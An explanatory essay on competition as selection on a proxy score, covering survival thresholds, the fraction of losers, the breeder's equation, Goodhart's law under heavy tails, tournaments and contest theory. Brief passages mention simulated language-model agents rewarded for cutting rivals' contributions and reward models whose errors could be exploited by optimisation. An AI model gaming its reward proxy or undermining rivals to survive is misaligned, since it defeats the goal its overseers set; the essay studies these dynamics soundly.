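# Competition as selection on a proxy: survival thresholds and the fraction of losers

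## Goals, proxies and survival thresholds

Many competitions rank people, firms or computer programs on a score that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Universities compare researchers by their publications, school systems compare teachers by test results, and investors compare companies by quarterly profit. Competitors who score too low may lose a post, a grant or a business. The score usually reflects the goal to some extent, so pressure to raise it does some good. But competitors can usually also raise their scores without advancing the goal, and the competition rewards that too.

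The goal of a competition is whatever its organisers, or society, want from it, such as reliable research or useful answers. The proxy is the score that determines which competitors succeed. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, the source of most of this vocabulary, Braganza (2022) argues that the goal and proxy will almost always differ, because organisers have to rank people now, with limited time and money. A journal editor would like to know whether a finding will replicate before accepting it, but nobody knows that yet. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) adds that people tend to pick whatever number is readily available. The h-index, a single figure for a scientist's citation record, takes its form largely from what a citation database could supply.

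### One hundred laboratories

Suppose 100 research laboratories depend on a single funder. The funder wants reliable findings, but it ranks the laboratories once a year by number of papers.

A laboratory can climb this ranking by working longer hours or hiring better people, which produces both more papers and more knowledge. It can also split one study into three papers, or run small, quick experiments that often give a positive result by chance. These last two practices are gaming, because they raise the proxy without serving the goal. Gaming doesn't have to be deliberate. A team that sincerely believes twenty subjects are enough will publish much the same papers as one that knows they are too few. A laboratory's proxy orientation is the degree to which its practices serve the paper count rather than the reliability of its findings.

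The funder then sets a survival threshold in the ranking. Laboratories below it are losers, and their share of the population is the fraction of losers, c. With 100 laboratories, c is 0.1 if the lowest 10 are at risk and 0.9 if the lowest 90 are.

Each loser has a probability p of being closed in a given year. This is the removal probability, which Braganza calls selection pressure. With N laboratories, the funder closes about c × p × N a year. It replaces each one with a new laboratory that takes its methods from one of the winners, so the population stays at 100.

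| Rule | c | Closures a year if p = 0.1 | p that gives nine closures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10 at risk | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest 50 at risk | 0.5 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Lowest 90 at risk | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |

Nine closures a year can therefore come from very different regimes. With c = 0.1 and p = 0.9, a laboratory in the bottom ten almost certainly closes, all others are secure, and newcomers may copy any of the 90 winners. With c = 0.9 and p = 0.1, every laboratory ranked 11th to 100th has the same 10% chance of closing each year, a persistent loser lasts ten years on average, and newcomers copy only the top ten. The selection intensity is how far those ten stand above the average, in standard deviations. Selection works by removing the worst laboratories in the first regime and by copying the best in the second.

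### Thresholds that move

"The lowest 50" is a percentile threshold, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of papers. If the threshold is eight papers a year and every laboratory starts splitting each study into two papers, the threshold rises to sixteen. The same 50 laboratories are still below it, and the funder gets twice as many papers but no more research. No laboratory has gained, but any that refused to split its studies would have fallen in the ranking.

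With an absolute threshold of, say, ten papers a year, all 100 laboratories could pass or all could fail. A laboratory with ten papers passes even if another has thirty. The fraction of losers depends on how the laboratories perform, so the funder cannot fix it in advance. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of this kind. Its simulated markets held twenty language-model agents, each of which went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. Bankruptcies averaged 0.74 a round in a market that fined wrong answers and 1.99 in a market that charged for long ones.

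Real survival thresholds are often partly absolute and partly relative. Bankruptcy looks absolute because the threshold is fixed at zero, but in most markets a firm's revenue depends on what its rivals charge. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) took positive profit as the condition of survival and observed that whether a firm earns it depends on how it performs relative to its actual competitors. The best firm can therefore survive even if every firm in the market performs poorly.

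Selection by relative standing also gives competitors a reason to harm each other, which an absolute bar does not. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an overseer removes the agent with the lowest contribution every ten turns, so cutting a rival's contribution helps an agent survive as much as raising its own does. Among the 100 laboratories, the equivalent would be a slow and hostile review of a competitor's manuscript.

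### Incentive: what competitors choose to do

A threshold can change a population through incentives or through selection. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that "incentivization or selection" on an imperfect proxy tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal.

Incentive is the more familiar of the two. The head of a laboratory learns where the threshold is, worries about falling below it, and changes what the laboratory does. This can happen before the funder has closed any laboratory. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption, contains a pure case of incentive. Each person incurs a penalty for producing less than the average, so the threshold rises as everyone improves. In equilibrium everyone produces the same amount and nobody incurs the penalty, but the threat of it still drives people to adopt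 more AI than is good for them collectively. Designers can also write the motive to beat others directly into an agent's objective. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) models the objective of each debating AI agent as a weighted sum of doing the task well and beating the others.

The best-known statements about proxies mostly concern incentives. The social scientist Donald Campbell argues in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. These are separate harms. When police fail to record complaints, they corrupt only their statistics, but when they give a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to extra burglaries, some of which he may never have committed, they also distort justice.

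The paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), gives several such cases. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. Soviet nail factories made their largest nails when planners measured output by weight and their smallest when planners measured it by number. This evidence is, as Campbell says, predominantly anecdotal. His comparison of Chicago's vote count with its census comes closer to an argument that distortion grows with how much depends on a number. People distrusted the vote count despite elaborate precautions, but they trusted the census, which had few. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while very little had depended on the census until shortly before Campbell wrote.

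Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that a pattern seen in past statistics tends to break down when policymakers start using it for control, as recounted in Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The most quoted version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from Marilyn Strathern's work on university audits. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that optimizing hard for a metric can fail.

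The management scholar Steven Kerr blamed whoever designs the rewards. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, observes that society hopes professors will teach well but pays them almost entirely for research and publications, partly because publications are easier to see and count. In another of his cases, an insurance company gave its "outstanding" clerks a rise of 5 per cent, limited to two people per section, and nearly everyone else got 4 per cent. Three absences or late arrivals in six months forfeited the whole rise. Many clerks cared little about the contest for the top two places, which had a very high fraction of losers and a prize of one percentage point. They took great care over attendance, where the threshold was absolute and everyone could pass. This is one anecdote, and the stakes differed along with the type of threshold,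 but it shows that limiting a prize to a few winners need not make people try hard.

### Selection: who remains and whom others copy

Selection can occur without competitors striving for anything. Pilgrim and colleagues, following the biologist Richard Lewontin, list its requirements as variation (competitors differ), heredity (they pass on some of what makes them different) and differential propagation (some last longer or spread further than others).

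The laboratories can meet all of these without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 of them run large, careful studies and publish six papers a year, and 50 run small, quick ones and publish twelve. The funder puts the lowest 50 at risk, and each of those closes with probability p = 0.1. In the first year about five careful laboratories close, and five new ones open, run by people who trained in quick laboratories and kept their methods. There are now 55 quick laboratories and 45 careful ones, and average output has risen from 9 papers to 9.3. The funder sees this as progress, but the findings have become less reliable, even though no laboratory has changed its protocols. The example of laboratories and papers comes from *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), which built a simulation around this idea.

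Alchian had made the general argument for markets. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be in a few hours without assuming that any driver planned ahead. In his business example, wages rise and every employer tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Even if they are all telling the truth, the average firm ends up using less labour, because firms that happen to use less have lower costs and survive more often. In Alchian's scheme, imitation is the counterpart of heredity, innovation of mutation, and positive profit of natural selection.

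Economists have drawn opposite lessons from this. Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, notes that evolutionary economists value the article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. Alchian's own claim was more modest than the second reading. Markets select among the actions that firms have actually tried, which may not include the best possible one. Firms can also survive by luck. To illustrate this, Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair stops when the players draw level. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a laboratory that has stayed above the survival threshold for decades may owe its survival to excellent methods, to methods that game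 the proxy, or to luck.

A researcher who follows individual laboratories can in principle tell incentive from selection, because incentive changes how the same laboratory behaves from one year to the next, while selection can change the mix of laboratories even if each one stays the same. Selection can spread only practices that some laboratory already has, whereas a laboratory head who fears closure can invent a new one. A funder could produce selection without incentive by closing laboratories under a secret rule, at least until someone guessed it, or incentive without selection by announcing closures and never carrying them out. Imitation blurs the distinction somewhat. A laboratory that copies a prolific neighbour has made a choice, but it need not understand why the neighbour's methods succeed, and the methods can spread without any laboratory closing.

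### Competition as the fraction of losers

Economists who study distorted incentives usually explain outcomes by individual decisions, while models of cultural evolution usually leave decisions out. Braganza combined the two approaches in one simulation, which required a single number for how competitive a system is. An earlier version of the work, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), defines competition most plainly, as the fraction of losing agents, meaning those in danger of removal at a given moment. In that version, c stands for competition as the agents experience it, and selection pressure stands for competition as the system carries it out.

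The definition gives a quantity anyone can measure, but it leaves out the consequences of losing, which largely explained what happened at Kerr's insurance company. It also confounds two possible causes of gaming. The number of closures is c × p × N, so raising c from 0.1 to 0.9 at a fixed p multiplies closures by nine and also changes the threat competitors face. If gaming then increases, either change could be the cause.

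A larger share of losers might increase gaming through selection or through incentives. The effect of selection is fairly easy to predict. With more closures and fewer laboratories to copy, whatever raises the paper count should spread faster, provided p does not fall to compensate. The effect on incentives is much harder to predict. A laboratory ranked 60th is safe when the lowest 10 are at risk. When the lowest 50 are at risk, it is ten places below the line, and a little gaming might save it. When the lowest 90 are at risk, it is fifty places below the line, and it may give up, or it may decide that only large-scale gaming could lift it that far.

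## The mathematics of removing the lowest scorers

Plant and animal breeders have long had a theory of how removing the lowest scorers changes a population. A breeder measures a herd, keeps the best animals as parents and wants to know how much better their offspring will be. The theory's formulas also apply to the 100 laboratories if the "parents" are the laboratories that newcomers copy. The formulas cover only selection, not incentives.

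### How far the survivors stand above the average

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and count them in standard deviations from the population mean. The survival threshold z is then the c-quantile, the score that a share c of the competitors fall short of. It is 0 when c = 0.5 and 1.28 when c = 0.9. The survivors make up the remaining share, 1 − c, and the selection intensity is their mean score:

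i(c) = [∫ x φ(x) dx, from z to ∞] / (1 − c) = φ(z) / (1 − c)

Here φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at x. The slope of φ at x is −xφ(x), so the integral of xφ(x) from z upwards is φ(z). At c = 0.9, the curve's height at the threshold is 0.1755, and dividing by the surviving fraction, 0.1, gives 1.75. *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh, 2016) derives the formula for truncation selection, by far the most common form of selection in breeding.

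| Fraction of losers, c | Threshold, z | Selection intensity, i(c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 3.37 |

Breeders look these values up in tables like the one in *Appendix*, on the Dutch agricultural education site Groen Kennisnet. Removing the lowest tenth barely raises the mean, because nine tenths of the population still count towards it. Going from c = 0.9 to c = 0.99 cuts the number of survivors tenfold but raises the intensity by only about half, because the bell curve thins out so fast that hardly anyone scores much higher. The values are slightly lower in small populations. The best of ten competitors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for the top tenth of a large population.

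The formula assumes that every loser is removed, but the funder in the laboratory example closes each loser with probability p. If the winners average i(c) above the mean, the losers must average i(c) × (1 − c)/c below it, because deviations from the mean sum to zero. A copy of a winner therefore scores i(c)/c higher, on average, than the loser it replaces. Each year the funder replaces a share c × p of the laboratories, so the population mean rises by p × i(c).

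Three regimes each close nine laboratories a year. In the first year, the mean rises by 0.18 standard deviations with c = 0.1 and p = 0.9, by exactly the same amount with c = 0.9 and p = 0.1, and by 0.14 with c = 0.5 and p = 0.18. The middle regime raises the mean less per closure because it has neither exceptionally bad losers nor exceptionally good winners. If p stays at 0.1, raising c from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the yearly rise by nine, from 0.02 to 0.18, but it also multiplies the number of closures by nine. So for selection alone, most of the apparent effect of the fraction of losers comes from the number of closures.

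In *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, Cantú-Paz makes a similar split for computer programs that evolve solutions to a problem. The total selection intensity is a weighted sum of two independent contributions, one from choosing which solutions to copy and one from choosing which to delete. Deleting the worst solutions creates considerable selection pressure even when the program picks the parents at random.

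### From survivors to successors

A high score among the survivors matters for the future only if their successors inherit whatever produced it. The breeder's equation expresses this:

R = h² × S = h² × i(c) × σ

The selection differential, S, is the gap between the survivors' mean score and the population's. It equals the selection intensity times the standard deviation of the scores, σ. The heritability, h², is the fraction of S that reappears in the next generation, and the response, R, is the resulting change in the mean. In *Selection Response*, Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama quote a definition of heritability as the fraction of the selection differential that a breeder can expect to gain, for a stated unit of selection. This definition also works outside genetics.

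Suppose that paper counts have a standard deviation of 3 and that c = 0.9. The surviving laboratories then publish 5.3 more papers a year than average. Some of that lead comes from methods that newcomers can copy, and some from luck, a rich university or one brilliant technician. If h² is 0.4, laboratories that copy the survivors will publish 2.1 more papers a year than average. If h² is zero, the next generation will publish no more than the last, however many laboratories the funder closes. The equation is strictly true for only one round, because selection changes the heritability, though Walsh notes that in practice it usually holds for several generations.

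The breeder's equation also covers selection on one measure to improve a different trait. The response in the desired trait is the selection intensity i(c), times the correlation between the measure and the heritable part of the trait, times the standard deviation of that heritable part. Breeders call the correlation the accuracy of selection. A more accurate measure can substitute for a harsher threshold. For example, removing half the population on a measure with an accuracy of 0.8 achieves nearly as much as removing 90% on a measure with an accuracy of 0.4 (0.64 against 0.70, in standard deviations of the heritable part). If the correlation is negative, selection makes the desired trait worse, and a harsher threshold makes it worse still.

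Breeders usually break this into smaller pieces and call it the correlated response, the change in a trait Y when they select only on a trait X:

CR = i(c) × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y

For a competition, X is the proxy and Y is the goal. The term h_X, the square root of the proxy's heritability, is the correlation between a competitor's score and the heritable part of that score. The product h_Y × σ_Y is the standard deviation of the heritable part of the goal. The remaining term, r, is the genetic correlation, which is the correlation between the heritable parts of the proxy and the goal. Every term except r is positive or zero, so the sign of r alone determines whether the goal rises or falls.

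Walsh illustrates this with fruit flies. Experimenters counted bristles on the abdomen and the side of the thorax, and bred for 25 generations from the 25 most extreme of every 100 flies of each sex. Selecting for high and low abdominal counts produced lines averaging 33.4 and 2.4 abdominal bristles. The same two lines averaged 26.4 and 12.8 thoracic bristles, although nobody had selected them for that trait. The difference was 13.6, compared with 35.5 between lines bred directly for high and low thoracic counts. From this and the reverse comparison, Walsh calculates a genetic correlation of 0.37 between the two counts.

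A correlation between traits among living competitors can be a misleading guide to how selection on one trait will change the other in the next generation. *Selection on Multiple Traits* (Walsh 2023) gives an example in which breeders select on trait X, and the animals they keep are also 5 units above average on trait Y. Trait Y has a heritability of 0.3, but its average will not necessarily rise by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units in the next generation. The change could be positive, negative or zero. If the traits are correlated only because some animals had better food, the animals kept are better on both traits but pass on none of their lead in Y.

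### Merit and gaming: an illustration

A toy example, with numbers chosen for convenience, shows what this means for a proxy. Let each competitor have a merit and a level of gaming, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy counts both, and gaming harms the goal at a rate k:

proxy = merit + gaming

goal = merit − k × gaming

The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, so the survivors' average score is √2 × i(c) above the mean. Merit and gaming contribute equally to the proxy, so each accounts for half of this, or i(c)/√2. At c = 0.5, the survivors average 0.56 above the mean in both merit and gaming, and at c = 0.9 they average 1.24 above it. Selection therefore changes the average value of the goal by (1 − k) × i(c)/√2.

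The fraction of losers determines the size of this change, and k determines its sign. Harsher selection improves the survivors' service to the goal if k is below 1 and worsens it if k is above 1, so no value of c makes a harmful competition useful. The survivors gain merit and gaming equally because the two are given equal variances. If gaming varied more than merit, the survivors would gain more gaming than merit, and a smaller k would be enough to make the total negative. The threshold for k would still be the same at every c.

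Now suppose that newcomers copy the survivors' gaming completely, but their merit is a fresh draw with mean 0. Let k = 0.5, so that gaming does half as much harm as merit does good.

| c | Survivors' gain in merit and in gaming | Goal among survivors | Goal among their successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 | +0.62 | −0.62 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | +0.94 | −0.94 |

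The survivors serve the goal better than average, so a funder that audited them would correctly find them better than the laboratories it had closed, and would probably conclude that the competition was working. It would see the problem only if it looked at the laboratories that opened afterwards, which serve the goal worse.

More generally, if successors inherit a share a of the survivors' extra merit and a share b of their extra gaming, the goal changes by (a − kb) × i(c)/√2. Whether the goal gains or loses now depends on how easily each trait is copied as well as on how harmful gaming is. A rule such as "stop at twenty subjects" probably spreads more easily than good judgement about which questions are worth asking, but that is a guess about laboratories, and the formula holds either way. If newcomers inherited all of the merit and none of the gaming, they would serve the goal twice as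 well as the survivors they copied.

### Heavy tails

These results assume that goal and proxy are jointly normal. The survivors' average goal then changes in proportion to i(c), and c doesn't affect the sign of that change. Raising c does make the proxy less informative among the survivors. The score here correlates 0.71 with merit across the whole population but only 0.38 among the top tenth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that for normal variables the correlation among the survivors tends to zero as the threshold rises, regardless of how goal and error depend on each other. They call the result benign when the goal keeps improving anyway.

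The direction of the effect can change when one component of the score has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A very high total then usually comes from a single enormous value of that component, whereas with two normal components it usually comes from both being fairly high. If the heavy-tailed component is gaming, a harsh threshold selects the competitors who game the most.

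In a crude version, one laboratory in every hundred fabricates data, which adds 10 to its score, and the others do no gaming. Merit is still standard normal, k is still 0.5, and only the threshold varies. The goal averages −0.05 in the population. At c = 0.5, fabricators are 2% of the survivors, and the survivors' goal averages 0.69. At c = 0.9 that average is 1.12, so harsher selection has helped. But at c = 0.95 fabricators are a fifth of the survivors and the average falls to 0.72. It is −1.17 at c = 0.98 and −5 at c = 0.99, where practically all the survivors are fabricators.

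El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find a similar rise and fall with smooth distributions. They model the proxy as the goal plus an independent error. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the average goal among the top scorers first climbs as selection tightens, then drops sharply, and in the limit returns to the average of the unselected population. In their plotted example, the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's, so the proxy looks almost perfect in the population as a whole.

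El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for such cases, which is that the share kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. The minimum share is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is sensitive to the assumed distribution of the goal. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail thinner than that of the error, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million.

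*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about what happens as the threshold rises without limit, assuming the error is independent of the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the survivors' average goal value returns to the population mean, so selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper bound, that average grows without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises this literature as showing that selection stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail, and becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

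The survivors can end up worse than the average competitor, as they do in the fabrication example, only if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which competitors with low goal values tend to have large errors, and the survivors' average goal value falls to its minimum as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the reverse of what the independent case would suggest, so how the error depends on the goal can matter as much as how heavy its tail is.

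El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a simulation with such a link. A recommendation algorithm serves a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They present the result as suggestive, and a simulation of one user can't support a stronger claim.

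It is hard to tell whether real proxies have heavy-tailed errors, because the evidence is in the rarest cases. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Both models' scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it. The theorem that guarantees good results also requires the errors to be independent of the goal, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice.

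### Lost variation and Robertson's limit

Selection depends on differences between competitors and also reduces them. After truncation, the survivors' scores keep a fraction 1 − i(c) × (i(c) − z) of the original variance, which is 71% at c = 0.1, 36% at c = 0.5 and 17% at c = 0.9. In animals, part of the loss carries over to the offspring, which breeders call the Bulmer effect. With a heritability of one half, Walsh's formula implies that one round of selection reduces the heritable variance by 7%, 16% and 21% at these three thresholds. Most of the reduction happens in the first few generations, after which the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction balances it. Laboratories that copy all their practices from one other laboratory don't reshuffle anything, so their loss of variance would continue until somebody invented a new practice.

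Harsh selection also loses variation by accident. A breeder who keeps only a few parents may discard a valuable gene simply because none of them happens to carry it. The geneticist Alan Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, worked out how this affects the furthest point that selection can reach using the variation already in a population. For a given starting population, the expected limit depends only on N × i, the effective number of parents times the selection intensity. A breeder who measures T animals keeps N = (1 − c) × T of them, so

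N × i = (1 − c) × T × φ(z)/(1 − c) = T × φ(z)

The bell curve is highest at z = 0, so the limit is furthest when the breeder keeps half the animals in each generation, a result that Robertson credits to Dempster. For 1,000 animals:

| c | Parents, N | Intensity, i(c) | N × i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 0.20 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.80 | 399 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1.75 | 175 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 2.67 | 27 |

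By this calculation, removing 10% and removing 90% lead to the same limit, but removing 90% reaches it far sooner. If N × i is low and the effects of genes add up, the total advance is about 2N times the gain in the first generation, and the population makes half of that advance within about 1.4N generations. *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, which builds on Robertson's theory, describes the same conflict, in which selecting only a few extreme individuals increases the short-term response but reduces the long-term one.

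Missing the optimum often makes little practical difference. Robertson's curves are nearly flat around one half when the population is large, and he observes that most reasonably efficient breeding programmes keep between 6% and 40%. He lists several defects in the model, including that it ignores the linkage of genes on the same chromosome, which would probably move the optimum to rather less than half. He thought the theory more useful for designing experiments than for predicting their results. It also deals only with existing variation, so it is of little use for a field in which people keep inventing new methods or new ways to game the measure.

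When competitors are selected on a proxy, Robertson's limit applies to the proxy. Keeping half of them moves the population furthest in the direction the proxy favors, even if that direction is harmful. Very harsh selection on a harmful proxy does its damage quickly and then runs out of variation. The outcome also depends more on chance, since Robertson expects copies of the same starting population to end up in quite different places when N × i is low.

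### Truncation, ranking and tournaments

Programmers face the same choice of threshold when they write genetic algorithms, programs that score a population of candidate solutions and fill the next generation with altered copies of the better ones. Truncation selection copies every candidate above a cut-off. Linear ranking gives each candidate an expected number of copies that falls in equal steps from the best to the worst. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random, copies the best one and repeats until the next generation is full.

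Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* shows that two-way tournaments and the steepest form of linear ranking have identical effects in expectation. A candidate that beats a share q of the population wins a two-way tournament with probability q and enters two per generation on average, so its expected number of copies is 2q. This number rises linearly with rank, from zero for the worst candidate to one for the median and two for the best.

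The intensity of a tournament is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of competitors in the tournament. For any tournament, there is therefore a truncation threshold that gives the same intensity.

| Tournament size | Selection intensity | Fraction of losers with the same intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | about 35% |
| 3 | 0.85 | about 53% |
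| 5 | 1.16 | about 70% |
| 10 | 1.54 | about 84% |

Cantú-Paz gives the formula for the selection intensity of tournaments and credits Blickle and Thiele with the one for linear ranking. The linear ranking formula gives 0.56 for the steepest line, the same as a two-way tournament, and 0.28 for a line half as steep. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of N answers from a language model, has the same intensity as an N-way tournament.

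Two selection schemes with the same intensity can have different effects. Truncation at 35% removes everyone in the bottom third, whereas a weak candidate can survive a two-way tournament by drawing a weaker opponent. After one round, the tournament leaves 68% of the original variance in scores, and truncation leaves 46%. Cantú-Paz recommends choosing the scheme that preserves more variance when two have the same intensity, because a population that becomes uniform too early may settle on a poor solution. This suggests that some luck in who survives is useful in a competition among people, at least if the organisers want to keep minority practices alive.

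Truncation, linear ranking and tournaments use only the order of the scores, so the margin by which a candidate wins doesn't affect how many copies it gets. Under score-proportional selection, a candidate with twice the score gets twice the copies, and the intensity equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. Half the laboratories in the earlier example publish six papers a year and half publish twelve, which gives a mean of 9, a standard deviation of 3 and an intensity of 0.33. If every laboratory padded its list with nine worthless papers, the intensity would fall to 0.17, but selection under a rank rule would not change.

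Score-proportional selection weakens as a population improves, because the ratios between candidates' scores approach one. Goldberg and Deb calculate how long the best candidate, starting as a single copy, takes to fill a population. For 256 candidates with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give about 1,400 generations under score-proportional selection and between ten and eleven under two-way tournaments. They consider the steady pressure of rank-based schemes such as tournaments an advantage, which it is if the score measures what it should. If the remaining differences in score are mostly noise or gaming, a rank-based scheme still selects for them just as strongly.

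Rank rules limit what a competitor can gain in one round from an extremely high score. Suppose that 99 laboratories publish about ten papers each and one publishes a thousand, nearly all of them worthless. If newcomers chose whom to copy in proportion to output, about half would copy the prolific laboratory. Under truncation at c = 0.9, a tenth would, and under two-way tournaments, about one in fifty would. Rank rules therefore slow the spread of the laboratory's methods but don't stop it, because the laboratory still ranks first. Under two-way tournaments, its imitators would roughly double in number every round.

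## Contest theory on how the share of losers changes behaviour

Contest theory, a branch of economics, models competitors' behaviour as a choice, whereas the breeders' formulas treat it as fixed. Each competitor weighs the effort needed for a higher score against the better chance of winning.

Much of the theory goes back to *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), which tries to explain why firms pay people by rank. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, which is far more than anyone's skills could improve in a day. Lazear and Rosen suggest that the president's salary is a prize that makes the people below work harder for years beforehand. In their rank-order tournament, two workers each decide how much to invest in their skills. A worker's output is this investment plus luck, and whoever produces more, by however small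 a margin, gets the larger of two prizes.

Investing a little more helps a worker only when the contest is close enough for the extra output to change the result. Each worker therefore invests up to the point where

marginal cost of investment = (winner's prize − loser's prize) × g(0)

Here g(0) is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck, which measures how likely a near-tie is. The workers are identical, so they invest the same amount and each wins half the time, as they would if neither invested anything.

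### The density of luck at the threshold

In a contest with many competitors, no single competitor can move the threshold, so each in effect plays against a fixed score. Theorists often assume infinitely many competitors, and *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that this is often easier to analyse than a large finite number.

Suppose that every laboratory's score is its effort e plus luck, and that luck follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If all the others choose effort e\*, the survival threshold is e\* + z, where z is the c-quantile of luck. A laboratory that chooses e stays above the threshold if its luck exceeds e\* + z − e. Its chance of winning rises with e at a rate equal to the density of luck at that point. When the laboratory makes the same effort as everyone else, the density is φ(z), so

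gain from a slightly higher score = V × φ(z)

where V is the stake, the difference in value between winning and losing. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, give the same result for luck of any distribution. A small push matters only to a competitor whose luck has left it almost exactly at the threshold, and φ(z) measures how common that is.

With a stake of 1, the gain is 0.40 at c = 0.5, 0.18 at both c = 0.1 and c = 0.9, and 0.03 at c = 0.99. The pressure to raise the score is therefore greatest when half the competitors lose.

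In the laboratory example, a loser closes only with probability p, so the pressure is p × V × φ(z). This pressure can be compared with the yearly effect of selection on the mean score, which was p × i(c).

| Rule | Closures a year | Selection, p × i(c) | Incentive, p × φ(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1, p = 0.9 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.158 |
| c = 0.5, p = 0.18 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.072 |
| c = 0.9, p = 0.1 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
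| c = 0.5, p = 0.1 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| c = 0.1, p = 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

Closing nearly all of the bottom ten laboratories has the same effect through selection as closing a tenth of the bottom ninety, but it gives nine times the incentive. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.9 at a fixed p makes selection nine times as strong but leaves the incentive unchanged. The incentive column uses the same V throughout. This is reasonable for the three rules that close nine laboratories a year, because equal laboratories with fresh luck each year have the same life expectancy under all three. With fixed p, a harsher threshold shortens life expectancy and so makes a place worth less, which would weaken the incentive.

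### A fixed stake and a fixed purse

These figures assume a fixed stake. Keeping a job is often like this, since it is worth about the same to its holder however many colleagues keep theirs. Other competitions share a fixed purse among the winners. If the purse comes to V per competitor, each winner receives V/(1 − c), and the pressure becomes

V × φ(z)/(1 − c) = V × i(c)

This is the selection intensity from the breeders' tables, although nobody in this model is selected or copied.

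| Fraction of losers, c | Pressure with a fixed stake | Pressure with a fixed purse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 2.67 |

When a funder goes from supporting half its applicants to supporting a tenth, the pressure on them can therefore rise or fall. It roughly doubles if the funder spends the same budget on fewer, larger grants, but falls by more than half if the budget has shrunk and grants stay the same size.

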